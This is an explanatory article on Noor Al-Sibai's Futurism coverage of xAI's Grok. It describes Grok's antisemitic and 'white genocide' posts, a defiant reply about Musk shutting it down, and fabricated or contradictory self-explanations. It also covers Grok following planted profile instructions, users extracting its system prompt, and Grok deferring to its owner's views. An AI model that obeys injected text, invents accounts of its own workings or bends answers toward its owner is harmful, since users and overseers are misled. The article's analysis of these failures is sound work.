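# Noor Al-Sibai's reporting on Elon Musk, xAI and the Grok chatbot

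## Noor Al-Sibai, Futurism and the Grok chatbot

Noor Al-Sibai is a journalist and senior staff writer at Futurism, an online news site about technology and science. One of her subjects is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI, which answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X. During 2025 Grok called Musk a leading spreader of misinformation, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts, and in July began calling itself "MechaHitler", the name of a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Musk meanwhile promoted the next version as "maximally truth-seeking". Futurism covered these episodes in short, mocking news posts by several writers, including Al-Sibai.

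In her Futurism profile, Al-Sibai calls herself "a committed generalist" and writes that she keeps coming back to NASA and private space companies, AI's effects on media and society, and the drug industry, especially weight-loss and diabetes drugs such as Ozempic. The profile doesn't include the date she joined Futurism. Her earlier employers include Truthdig, Raw Story, Bustle and Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media. In 2024 she published *Myspace Scene Queens*, part of a book series on internet history.

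Two Futurism articles on Grok are confirmed as hers, and there may be more:

- Al-Sibai's *Grok Is Rebelling Against Elon Musk, Daring Him to Shut It Down*, published by 1 April 2025. A user on X warns Grok that Musk might switch it off, Grok posts a defiant reply, and Al-Sibai tries to get the same reply herself.
- Al-Sibai's *You Are Being Updated This Week*, from June 2025. Musk announces a change to Grok after it cites Media Matters and Rolling Stone against a conservative account on X.

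The date of the first article comes from Boing Boing (2025), a blog that retold the story on 1 April. Neither article discusses Musk's warnings about the dangers of AI.

### What Grok is, and what xAI can change in it

Grok is both a chat assistant and an account on X. *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, a guide by Rumage last updated in March 2026, describes Grok as running on xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 models, searching the web and drawing on live posts from X. People can talk to it privately in a chat window, as with ChatGPT. They can also write "@grok" in a post, with or without a question, and Grok's account replies publicly in the same thread. Al-Sibai described this tagging function as new in spring 2025.

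Grok's replies to users who tag it are public, which explains a good deal about the press coverage. Anyone can screenshot a strange reply, and a reporter can write about it without access to xAI, whereas a strange answer in a private chat usually stays private. The user who tags Grok also chooses the wording of the question and often sets the tone, and a screenshot of the reply alone leaves that out.

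Grok's output depends on what xAI does at two quite different stages, and reporters do not always keep them apart.

The developer first trains the model by running enormous quantities of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in small steps until it predicts text well. Further rounds of training favour the sort of answer the developer wants. This takes a long time and a great deal of computing power. The trained model consists of numbers, so it contains no sentence that someone could delete to stop it being rude.

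A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the developer places ahead of each user's question, and the model processes it afresh every time. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt. In July 2025, according to PolitiFact, the company added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Futurism quotes the rest of the line, "as long as they are well substantiated", from xAI's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. An employee can add or delete such a line in minutes, and the next answer will reflect the edit. Users can also sometimes get a chatbot to print its system prompt, which is how outsiders have learned of instructions that a company did not mean to publicize.

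Al-Sibai's first Grok article doesn't distinguish training from prompting. She writes that someone at xAI had "attempted to train Grok out of" criticising Musk, which backfired when a user got the chatbot to reveal "those instructions". If the chatbot could print them, they were in the system prompt. This loose use of "train" is ordinary English and harmless in a joke, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether xAI changed the model or only its prompt. Musk's wording is no more precise. "You are being updated this week" could mean a new sentence in the prompt, a different ranking of news sources in Grok's searches or a new model.

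xAI, which Musk and eleven co-founders set up in March 2023, bought X in an all-stock deal that he announced on 28 March 2025, as Silverman (2025) recounts in *Elon Musk's AI Grift*. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has owned xAI since 2026, according to the *xAI (company)* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, and by September 2026 the Associated Press was calling the business SpaceXAI.

At the time of nearly all the incidents, the company that made Grok also ran the site where the chatbot posted. The company could change Grok's instructions and delete the chatbot's posts.

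### How Futurism puts a story together

Futurism is a commercial site that covers subjects including robots, transport, medicine and space. Its pages carry the copyright line of the media company Recurrent and a notice that the site may earn money from product links. Its Grok stories typically open with a punning label ("Going Rogue", "Grok-ocide"), followed by a long headline that gives a verdict and a one-line joke. The text runs to a few hundred words and is based on a public post on X or another outlet's report. The writer adds background, makes fun of Musk and ends with a link to the previous Grok story.

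Maggie Harrison Dupré wrote the May 2025 story *Elon Musk's Unhinged Grok AI Is Rambling About "White Genocide"*, which has sometimes been attributed to Al-Sibai. It is a good example of the method. Dupré credits Aric Toler, a visual investigative journalist at The New York Times, with spotting the posts and Gizmodo with the first report. She quotes several exchanges that readers could look up, including one in which a user had asked about a video of a piglet. She also cites New York Times reporting that South African police data do not support the claim of genocide, and notes the White House's decision that week to speed up the admission of white South Africans as refugees. She asked xAI and X for comment but had no answer by publication.

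A reader can trace nearly every factual statement in the piece to a named outlet or a public post, which is more sourcing than the tone suggests. The piece is weaker on what caused the posts. Dupré correctly says the reason is unclear, but then asks whether Musk had "press[ed] too hard on one of Grok's knobs". Her only evidence for that was the timing and his known interest in the subject. Although she phrases it as a question, it is the part a reader is likely to remember.

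Futurism had also presented Grok early on as a creature turning against its maker. One of its first headlines about the chatbot was "Elon Musk's Grok AI Turns on Its Creator, Completely Trashes Elon," for a story about how well Grok insulted Musk. Another described Musk's fans as "horrified" that Grok sounded progressive. Regular readers already knew this storyline by the time Al-Sibai wrote about Grok rebelling.

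### One article taken apart

Al-Sibai's "rebelling" story starts from an exchange on X. A user advised Grok to go easier on Musk, because Musk "might turn you off". Grok replied publicly that Musk, as head of xAI, "likely has control over me". It repeated that it had labelled him "a top misinformation spreader", and added that xAI had "tried tweaking my responses" to prevent this. If Musk did turn it off, Grok wrote, "it'd spark a big debate on AI freedom vs. corporate power."

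All of that comes from X. Al-Sibai's own contribution was to put the question to Grok herself. The first reply was evasive. She tried again with wording closer to the original user's and a mention of Grok's apparent criticisms of Musk, and got a proper but mild answer. It included a denial that Grok criticised anyone, "Elon included", and the words "that's his call" about being shut down.

Al-Sibai concedes that this answer is less feisty than the reply on X, but says it "definitely resembles the antagonism" of other recent Grok output. The answer supports the headline less than she suggests, because it leaves the decision to Grok's owner and does not dare him to do anything. The test is better evidence that the defiance depended on how the question was asked, and that it did not return even when a reporter steered Grok towards it. She made only two attempts, however, and a chatbot can answer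 the same question differently each time. Her test may also have differed from the original exchange. She calls the original "tweet-Grok", which suggests that she used the chat window rather than tagging Grok publicly, and xAI can give the two different instructions.

xAI did try to stop Grok from naming Musk, but the evidence for this is the instructions that a user had extracted earlier, which Al-Sibai mentions in passing. Grok's own statement about xAI adds nothing to that evidence. A chatbot has no memory of its developer's meetings. It produces text that fits the conversation so far, and a user who warns an AI that its owner may shut it down has set up a familiar science fiction scene. Grok also draws on live posts from X, where people had been discussing xAI's attempt, so it may have picked up the story there.

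Her small experiment is the most useful part of the article, and the part other outlets reported least well. Boing Boing paraphrased Grok's original reply as "make me", then mentioned the experiment, saying that Grok "played it a bit cooler" for Futurism. eWeek, a technology news site, printed Grok's answer to Futurism almost whole but still presented the chatbot as "openly defying its 'boss'". Neither mentioned that the first attempt had failed. eWeek did add a finding that is hard to reconcile with the picture of Grok as a truthful rebel. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism had found that Grok 3 gave incorrect citations for news 94% of the time, the worst result of any chatbot they examined.

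### The June article and the quarrel over sources

Al-Sibai's second piece is better supported than the first, even though it includes no experiment, because its central quotation comes from Musk. Grok had associated the popular conservative account catturd2 with "right-wing extremism". When the account's owner objected, Grok cited reports by Media Matters and Rolling Stone. Musk publicly told the chatbot, "Your sourcing is terrible." He added that only "a very dumb AI" would believe those two outlets and that an update would come that week.

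Musk himself said that he disliked an answer because of its sources and that he would have Grok changed, so this doesn't have to be inferred from the chatbot's output. His post doesn't establish whether the change was made, or at which of the two stages. Al-Sibai's word for it, "lobotomize", could cover any of these possibilities.

Al-Sibai goes further than the exchange supports. Her headline calls Grok's sources "reliable" and Musk's view "misinformation", and she treats Grok's assessment of the account as true without checking the two reports or describing their contents. The reports may well have been sound. But Media Matters is also one of her former employers, a fact that appears in her profile but not in the article, and readers would want to know it when judging whether the sources are reliable. This doesn't cast doubt on the exchange itself, which anyone on X could read.

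The article also gives a short history of Grok up to that point, in which Al-Sibai suggests that Futurism's reporting influenced xAI. She writes that racist users had repeatedly manipulated Grok into posting slurs in March, and that "it appears" xAI updated the chatbot after Futurism reported on this. She is right to hedge, because her only evidence is the order of events and she says it is unclear what xAI fixed.

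The June dispute was one of at least three public complaints Musk made within about two months about which outlets Grok treated as credible. In May, Al-Sibai's colleague Dupré reported in *Why Elon Musk Is Furious and Publicly Raging at His Own AI* that he was angry at Grok for trusting The Atlantic and the BBC. According to Al-Sibai, the week before the catturd2 post he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" for writing that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and more deadly than violence from the left. In early July, a few weeks after the last of these complaints, xAI told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

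The best-known Futurism stories on what followed are by Victor Tangermann, a senior editor at the site. *Before Grok's HitlerGate Debacle, X's Head of Product Tweeted Something Absolutely Wild* is about Nikita Bier, who had joined X as head of product about a week before the MechaHitler posts. *Elon Boasts of Grok's Incredible Cognitive Power* covers the livestream that same week in which Musk presented Grok 4 as the "smartest AI in the world". The second story is put together in Futurism's usual way. Musk's boasts come from the livestream, his excuse for the MechaHitler posts comes from X, and the only inside information, from a person who had worked closely with Grok models, comes from another publication, The Information.

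## What Grok posted, as recorded in screenshots and news reports

The catturd2 article includes a short list of Grok's earlier failures. Al-Sibai singles out the racial slurs of March 2025 as the most disturbing and gives half a sentence to a "brief affair with Holocaust denial" in May. She doesn't mention that month's "white genocide" posts. She focuses on Musk's threat to alter Grok and treats the bigotry as a problem already dealt with. She writes that Grok is back to its truth-seeking roots "sans bigotry", but it posted praise of Hitler within weeks of the article.

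Neither of Al-Sibai's two confirmed articles covers the South Africa posts in detail, and neither covers anything from July onwards. Accounts of those incidents come from her colleagues and other outlets.

### May 2025: South Africa, then the Holocaust

On Wednesday 14 May, a baseball podcast's X account asked Grok for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson. Grok brought up "white genocide", the far-right claim that white South Africans are the victims of organised killing. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) opens with this exchange. Grok raised the same subject when other users asked about HBO Max's latest name change or the new pope. One user asked for context on a video of Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, discussing a budget bill. Grok replied that it couldn't check the claim against the bill, then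 debated "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song.

Dupré prints the exchange about the piglet video in full. The user had written only "@grok analysis" under the video, and Grok's reply brought up white genocide. After the user objected, Grok wrote that "the video is indeed about a pig, not white genocide", then returned to white genocide in the same reply.

In the examples that Dupré quotes, Grok mostly does not endorse the claim, so headlines about "rants" are slightly misleading. Its first reply to the piglet user calls the evidence for genocide "inconclusive", and its second says the claims lack evidence. A reply that Gizmodo reproduced is similarly sceptical of "both sides". That still lends credibility to a conspiracy theory by presenting it as an open debate. But the plainest sign of a malfunction was that Grok brought up a subject unrelated to what people had asked.

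The episode lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Short-Circuits With ‘White Genocide’ Rants* drew on reporting by NBC News, which counted more than 20 such posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

Soon afterwards, a user asked Grok, "How many Jews did Hitler kill?", according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site. Grok gave the figure of around six million, attributed it to "mainstream sources", and said it was sceptical of such figures without primary evidence, since "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". In the same answer it called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide. Grok thus acknowledged the Holocaust but cast doubt on the number of dead, which is a standard technique of Holocaust deniers. Its ground for doubt was false because, as Futurism pointed out, the Nazis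 kept meticulous records and Germany has preserved them.

CTech dates the reply to the day after the South Africa posts, which would be Thursday, but Futurism dates it to the weekend. Perhaps Grok posted it on Thursday and it spread a couple of days later. Futurism also calls the person who asked "a random provocateur", although the question, as CTech prints it, is one a schoolchild might ask. Grok's later replies about the episode contradicted each other. One defended the answer as nuanced, and another attributed it to a programming error.

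### July 2025: a surname, Hitler and "MechaHitler"

The July posts began to spread on Tuesday 8 July. A user had posted a photo of a woman, and someone asked Grok, "who is this lady?" Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg, called her a radical leftist, and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in that month's flash floods in Texas. It added, "that surname? Every damn time, as they say." Gizmodo explained that antisemites on social media use the phrase as code, posting it under a Jewish surname to suggest that Jews are behind whatever has gone wrong.

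When users asked what it had meant, Grok spelled the idea out in a reply quoted by CBS News, linking surnames "like 'Steinberg'" with extreme left-wing activism. It presented this as noticing a pattern, a framing it used often. *When AI goes full Nazi*, a record of the July posts by the Online Hate Prevention Institute (OHPI) in Australia, describes "noticing" as a common way for bigots to avoid responsibility by claiming only to have pointed out a fact.

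The accusation against the woman was also baseless. Kiley reported in the Daily Dot that the Steinberg account was probably fake. NPR traced what seems to be the same video to 2021, four years before the floods, and found no apparent link between the woman and the account Grok had tagged. Grok posted at one point that it had identified the wrong person, but then continued posting as before.

The posts then got worse. Grok praised Hitler, took the name MechaHitler, used racial slurs and, as Tangermann reported, called for a "second Holocaust". It also published violent and sexual material about a named X user. Wakerell-Cruz reported the violent and sexual posts in *Elon Musk’s Grok praises Hitler, posts violent, sexual content*, a story for the conservative site The Post Millennial, and noted that Grok's account had nearly five million followers at the time.

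*Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reports that xAI was removing posts by Wednesday, after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The company stopped Grok from replying in text and for a while let it post only images. During the deletions, Grok posted jokes about how fast xAI was removing its posts. *MechaHitler*, a video by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit much concerned with the risks of AI, says the meltdown lasted 16 hours.

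In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes the May episode from the July one. He treats May as an absurd quirk in which Grok kept bringing up one subject. In July, Grok adopted the vocabulary and in-jokes of the neo-Nazis who post on X and applied them to whatever subject came up.

### Images in the winter of 2025–26, and profiles in August 2026

At the end of 2025, users found that they could reply to someone's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini" and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. Most of the targets were women and girls, and some were children. Musk "played into and promoted" the trend at one point, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). (CSAM means child sexual abuse material.) By then xAI was being sued over the images and had itself sued one of the users. In November 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok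 AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on further cases, in which several plaintiffs allege that Grok made naked images from photos taken of them as children.

With the images, the user asked for exactly what Grok produced, so there is no doubt about whether a leading question prompted it. That does little for xAI's defence, because the person pictured had not requested the image and was harmed once it was public.

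On 15 August 2026, IBTimes UK (2026) reported that users had got Grok to publish offensive messages that month, including an obscene accusation against Musk, through the text in their X profiles. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a chatbot follows instructions placed in background material as though they had come from its developer or the person asking. A user could put the instructions in a profile and then tag Grok with an innocent question. Three days later, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) added that Grok had also called for an assassination, and that Grok had attributed the posts to a "prompt-injection glitch".

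### How much a screenshot proves

If a post is still publicly visible on Grok's own account, then Grok produced it. Even one such post can embarrass a company that promises a truthful and well-behaved chatbot, and readers can confirm it without statistics.

NBC counted more than 20 posts in May, but none of these reports gives the number of replies Grok posted on the same day, so we can't use them to calculate how frequent such posts were. People also share the worst replies they have seen rather than a random sample, and a reply that goes viral makes more people want one of their own. Kiley describes this happening in July, when users began posting more and more strange answers from Grok after the surname thread had drawn attention. The number of screenshots from that Tuesday therefore reflects public interest as well as the chatbot's behavior.

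Screenshots that omit the user's side of the exchange are also a problem, though least of all for the May posts. Those users asked about unrelated things, such as baseball and piglets, and showed no interest in South Africa, but they all got replies about it within hours of each other, which no trick by a single user would produce.

The role of users was more mixed in July. "Who is this lady?" is a neutral question, and Grok supplied the antisemitism unasked, although the account was probably fake, which suggests that somebody was trying to provoke a reaction. Later in the day, users were plainly trying to elicit such posts. OHPI found that Grok produced neo-Nazi content in response to "any related prompt", so people were prompting it, but it needed very little prompting. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said that Grok had reinforced leanings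 triggered by users. That explanation fits the later posts much better than the first one.

The August 2026 thread is the hardest case to judge from screenshots. Even an image of the complete thread, including the question, would not show the cause, because the instructions were on the user's profile page, and the user could delete them a minute later. A reader who saw only the thread would wrongly conclude that Grok had attacked its owner unprompted, as it had brought up South Africa unprompted in May.

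Screenshots can also be forged, since anyone with a web browser can change the text of a post on their own screen and take a picture of it. In *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, a Futurism story from May 2025, Landymore says that Futurism could not verify all the screenshots then in circulation, that many of Grok's original replies had disappeared, and that one of the first users to get a "confession" out of the chatbot seemed to have lost their account.

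There are good reasons to take down a post that praises Hitler, but deletion makes all of these problems worse, because nobody can then check the wording, read the rest of the thread or tell a real screenshot from a fake. The damage to the record for July is limited. Gizmodo and CBS News quote the surname post in matching words, eWeek noted that many of the other posts were still up when it published, and xAI publicly acknowledged "inappropriate posts" by Grok. The acknowledgement confirms that the episode happened but does not authenticate any particular image, and Gizmodo and CBS News may both have worked from the same screenshot.

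Reporters can learn more by putting the question to Grok again, as Al-Sibai did in the spring of 2025. Gizmodo later did this with a dilemma in which Grok had to choose between destroying Musk's brain and killing all the world's Jews. Grok again chose the killing, which shows that its earlier answer was not forged. When Gizmodo changed the dilemma so that destroying the brain would also destroy Grok, Grok said it would destroy the brain without hesitation. Changing one detail reversed the answer, which is a reason not to read either one as Grok's settled view.

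### Tay and other chatbots

Before Grok, Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist and antisemitic messages on the same social network, then called Twitter. Microsoft released Tay in March 2016 to chat with young people, but users baited it into making the posts, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. NPR mentioned Tay in its July report. The Intercept (2025) described Grok's posts as the latest example of a continuous pattern of hateful output from AI, which it attributed to training on "social media slop".

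Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised by the posts, since developers initially train large language models on unfiltered text from the internet. This helps xAI's defenders somewhat, because any company that trains a model this way gives it the raw material for a Nazi tirade.

But Hall also said that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content, and the comparison with other chatbots does not explain those changes. eWeek found a reply from 21 June in which Grok called a slur against disabled people "widely offensive", and contrasted it with Grok's output after the July update. The internet had not become noticeably more hateful in those two and a half weeks. Unlike Microsoft, xAI also had a warning from nine years earlier that people on this network would try to make a chatbot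 praise Hitler.

The comparison with Microsoft's Tay fits Grok's later posts of July 2025 fairly well, and those of August 2026, when users again tried to make a chatbot post offensive things. It doesn't fit the posts of May 2025, when Grok answered a question about a shortstop with a paragraph on South African farm murders without being provoked.

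## How xAI explained the incidents, and what prompts and tests showed

In February 2025, three months before the South Africa posts, a user asked the newly released Grok 3 who was the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and demanded to see its instructions. Grok printed a line telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed that the line was genuine. In posts on X, reported by Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*, he said that an employee had added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", that xAI had removed it once users pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point." He said the employee had come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and "hadn't fully absorbed" xAI's culture.

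The instruction's existence is well established. A user extracted the text, a senior engineer admitted to it, and TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) describes reproducing the behaviour once before Grok went back to naming Trump. The rest of Babuschkin's account depends on his word. Nobody outside xAI knows who the employee was, and the detail about OpenAI was convenient, since Musk had been feuding with that company for years. That detail also explains very little, because a person's previous job doesn't give them the power to rewrite a public chatbot's instructions alone.

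Al-Sibai wrote about this episode in *Elon Musk's Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources*, the earliest of her three known articles on Grok. She gives the company's account, follows it with "Whether or not you believe that excuse" and later calls the situation "credulity-straining". She reports the speculation that Musk was involved and Babuschkin's denial, but has no evidence of her own for either.

Al-Sibai checks what she can. Futurism asked Grok who spreads the most disinformation on X and had it print its instructions. Grok named Musk, with caveats, and the printed instructions no longer contained the offending line. Al-Sibai therefore reasonably accepts Babuschkin's claim that users could inspect the prompt, but still doubts his story about the employee. She also correctly places the instruction in the system prompt, so her looser use of "training" in the spring article looks like a slip.

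Her article also reports that after Grok said Musk and Trump both deserved the death penalty, xAI added an instruction to the prompt that if a user asks who deserves to die, Grok should answer that an AI is not allowed to choose. xAI made this change and the earlier one, which deleted a sentence from the prompt to restore an answer, within about a week of launching Grok 3.

### May 2025: an "unauthorized modification"

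xAI explained the South Africa posts the day after they appeared. In the statement, which 404 Media added to its story, the company said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not print the wording or name the person responsible. According to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the change had bypassed the company's code review.

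A sentence about South Africa can end up in an answer about baseball because of how a chatbot receives its input. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* has a good example, in which a user asked Grok to confirm the salary of the Toronto Blue Jays pitcher Max Scherzer. Roughly, this is what happens:

1. xAI's software takes the system prompt, which is the same for every user that day. Suppose it now includes a line saying that Grok should treat white genocide as real and mention the song "Kill the Boer".
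2. The software adds the thread, here a post about Scherzer's pay.
3. It adds the user's question, which asks whether the figure is right.
4. The model receives all of this as one long text and generates a reply a piece at a time, with every part of the text able to influence each piece.

Instructions in the system prompt can affect answers on any subject, including baseball. Ordinarily the added material concerns tone and length, so the thread and the question determine the subject. A line that demands particular content competes with them. The user who asked about Scherzer got a reply that called white genocide "highly debated" and cited "Kill the Boer", but also said that South African courts had called the narrative "imagined". Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the reply never mentioned baseball. The reply isn't proof of anything, but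 a conflict between an instruction and the model's training could well produce this sort of muddle.

*Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, by Foulds, Feldman and Pan, reports that independent researchers added similar text, including the words "always regard the claims of 'white genocide' in South Africa as true", before ordinary questions. Grok then brought up South Africa in answers about baseball statistics and HBO's name changes. So one added instruction is enough to produce what people saw on 14 May. The test can't show xAI's wording or whether the change was unauthorised.

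xAI also made two promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, and it would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". It kept the first within days. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* notes that xAI and Anthropic were then two of the only major AI companies to make their prompts public, and that Grok's told it to be "extremely skeptical". Grok had used the word "skeptical" that same week about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The instruction may have contributed to that answer, but this is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it.

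### Grok's explanations of itself

Before xAI made any statement, users asked Grok what was wrong with it. Landymore quotes a reply in which Grok wrote that it had instructions "to accept white genocide as real", and his headline presents this as Grok's claim that Musk was responsible. By the next day, Grok was replying that its creators had not given it such instructions and that the cause was a glitch in the weighting of its training data. xAI then blamed a change to the prompt, which fits Grok's earlier answer and contradicts the later one.

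Landymore warns that chatbots invent plausible answers, and observes that Grok was citing users' posts and news reports as evidence of the tampering. Grok could have assembled the right answer from other people's suspicions, so its statements shouldn't be read as a confession followed by a cover-up. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, got Grok to print what it presented as the exact instruction, including the words "even if the query is unrelated", but she too cautioned that it might be an invention. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought the wording was probably made up but the gist roughly right. He suspected that the instruction had gone to a separate program that analysed posts and sent notes to Grok.

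A prompt that a chatbot prints is better evidence than its opinion about its own behaviour, because the prompt is part of the text the model is processing and people can compare copies. xAI confirmed the February wording but never confirmed the May wording.

Grok's answers about its own system prompt can be misleading. In July 2025 a user of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of the chatbot, asked for its system prompt and got a refusal. The user asked whether this was because the prompt forbade it, and Grok answered "Yes." Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, first took this as a sign that xAI had become more secretive. He later added that the site might have failed to display the prompt because of its formatting.

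Grok's account on X carries both the chatbot's replies and official statements by xAI's staff, so it can be unclear who wrote a post. On the evening of 8 July the account announced that it was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts". Czopek attributes this to Grok, while The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* attributes what appears to be the same announcement to xAI. The attribution matters because a statement by staff commits the company, whereas the chatbot may have made the claim up.

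### July 2025: three accounts of MechaHitler

On 21 June, Musk had asked people on X for "things that are politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training Grok. The replies that Czopek collected included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. It is unknown whether xAI trained Grok on any of them. But over the weekend of 4 July, xAI did add the published line about not shying away from politically incorrect claims. According to NPR, it removed that line on 8 July, the day the antisemitic posts spread.

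Many people reasonably thought the line was the cause. On 9 July, Musk instead said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". His explanation cannot explain the reply about the surname, which followed a neutral question, and The Decoder notes that observers had seen other antisemitic replies with no obvious prompting.

xAI's own account, late that Friday, was more candid. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company blamed an update containing "deprecated code", meaning old code that developers no longer intend to use. The code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", extremist ones included. The company insisted that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. It had run ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones made the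 difference, and Willison reproduces the three passages it identified:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should pick up the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging".

xAI's account helps explain how the posts escalated. If a thread is full of neo-Nazi jokes and Grok's instructions call for a reply in the same tone, the most likely reply is another neo-Nazi joke. This also undercuts Musk's version. Users did provoke Grok, but by xAI's account the company had instructed it to match their tone.

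Outsiders could not check xAI's explanation, because the instructions it blamed for its worst failure were missing from the prompts it had published. Willison searched the public history of those prompts and did not find the line about offending people. Two months before giving this explanation, xAI had promised to show users what it was telling Grok.

The timing also suggests two separate changes. KEYT, a Californian television station, says xAI froze Grok's account on Tuesday evening. It also reports xAI's statement that the faulty update was active for 16 hours. If the 16 hours ended with the freeze, the update went live early on Tuesday, about two days after the line on politically incorrect claims. That would support xAI's decision to blame the update, although the published line was still in force and may have made the problem worse.

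The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt alone could explain Grok's behavior. He argued that a small prompt change wouldn't push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have been laxer about safety in the model itself. Bicking gives no test results, but xAI's account doesn't resolve his objection. Ablations on the instructions show which sentence triggered the behavior, but not why the model was so susceptible to it.

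### Changing the prompt and nothing else

The New York Times ran the most systematic outside test. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters used Grok's interface for programmers to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with the system prompts that xAI had used over the preceding months.

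One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the July prompt, which followed Musk's complaint about Grok's answer on this subject, Grok said data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy.

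The results are more mixed than the headline suggests. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as finding that about a third of the answers had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A short instruction evidently can't set a model's politics on every subject. Still, a version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the slant.

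xAI published these edits, and they were not the work of a rogue employee. Some followed Musk's public complaints. On 15 July, xAI restored Grok's permission to be politically incorrect, a week after removing it.

### Grok 4 and Musk's posts

Grok 4 came out on 9 July, and within two days users noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes paying for an account and asking for a one-word answer to the question "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict". Grok answered "Israel". Its reasoning trace showed that it had searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)" and commented that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence".

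Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, had recorded the same behaviour. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports his count that 54 of the 64 citations behind one answer referred to Musk's views. Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions* breaks the 64 down into 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, so at least 25 of the web pages must have been about him. Because the count covers a single answer, it doesn't measure how often Grok did this. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* also confirmed the behaviour with the question "Should we colonize Mars?", and The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) mentions similar searches on abortion and immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

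Willison looked for a hidden instruction to agree with Musk, but found no mention of Musk in the system prompt or the search tool's instructions. His best guess was that Grok had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so used Musk's views as a guide when someone asked for its opinion.

Two variations support him. When he changed "who do you" to "who should one", Grok ran several searches and produced a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides. When another user kept the original wording, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". A standing instruction to follow Musk would probably still have applied after the pronoun changed.

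On 15 July, xAI gave nearly the same explanation. Willison (2025) quotes its statement that the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". In a related fault, Grok 4 had answered "MechaHitler" when people asked for its surname, because it searched the web and found the jokes about that name. xAI added an instruction that responses must not come from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI", and another that Grok must not search for its own identity.

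This is the best supported of xAI's explanations, because an outsider had reached it first and readers could see the searches. In giving it, xAI also admitted that the cause lay deeper than the prompt. In a note in the prompt, which The Decoder quotes, xAI called the behaviour undesirable in "a truth-seeking AI" and said that "a fix to the underlying model" was coming. The new lines were a temporary patch. xAI has not explained what in Grok's training led it to look for its owner's opinion, and it had released no safety report for Grok 4 that might have helped.

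Musk returned to blaming users in November 2025. *Grok (chatbot)*, an encyclopedia article, dates the release of Grok 4.1 to 17 November. Within days, Grok was praising Musk extravagantly, even rating him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk attributed this to "adversarial prompting", or questions designed to trick the chatbot. Some of the questions no doubt were, but he gave no prompt line or test result, so his explanation is weaker than xAI's July account of the searches. A fair test would ask Grok for the same comparisons with another billionaire in place of Musk.

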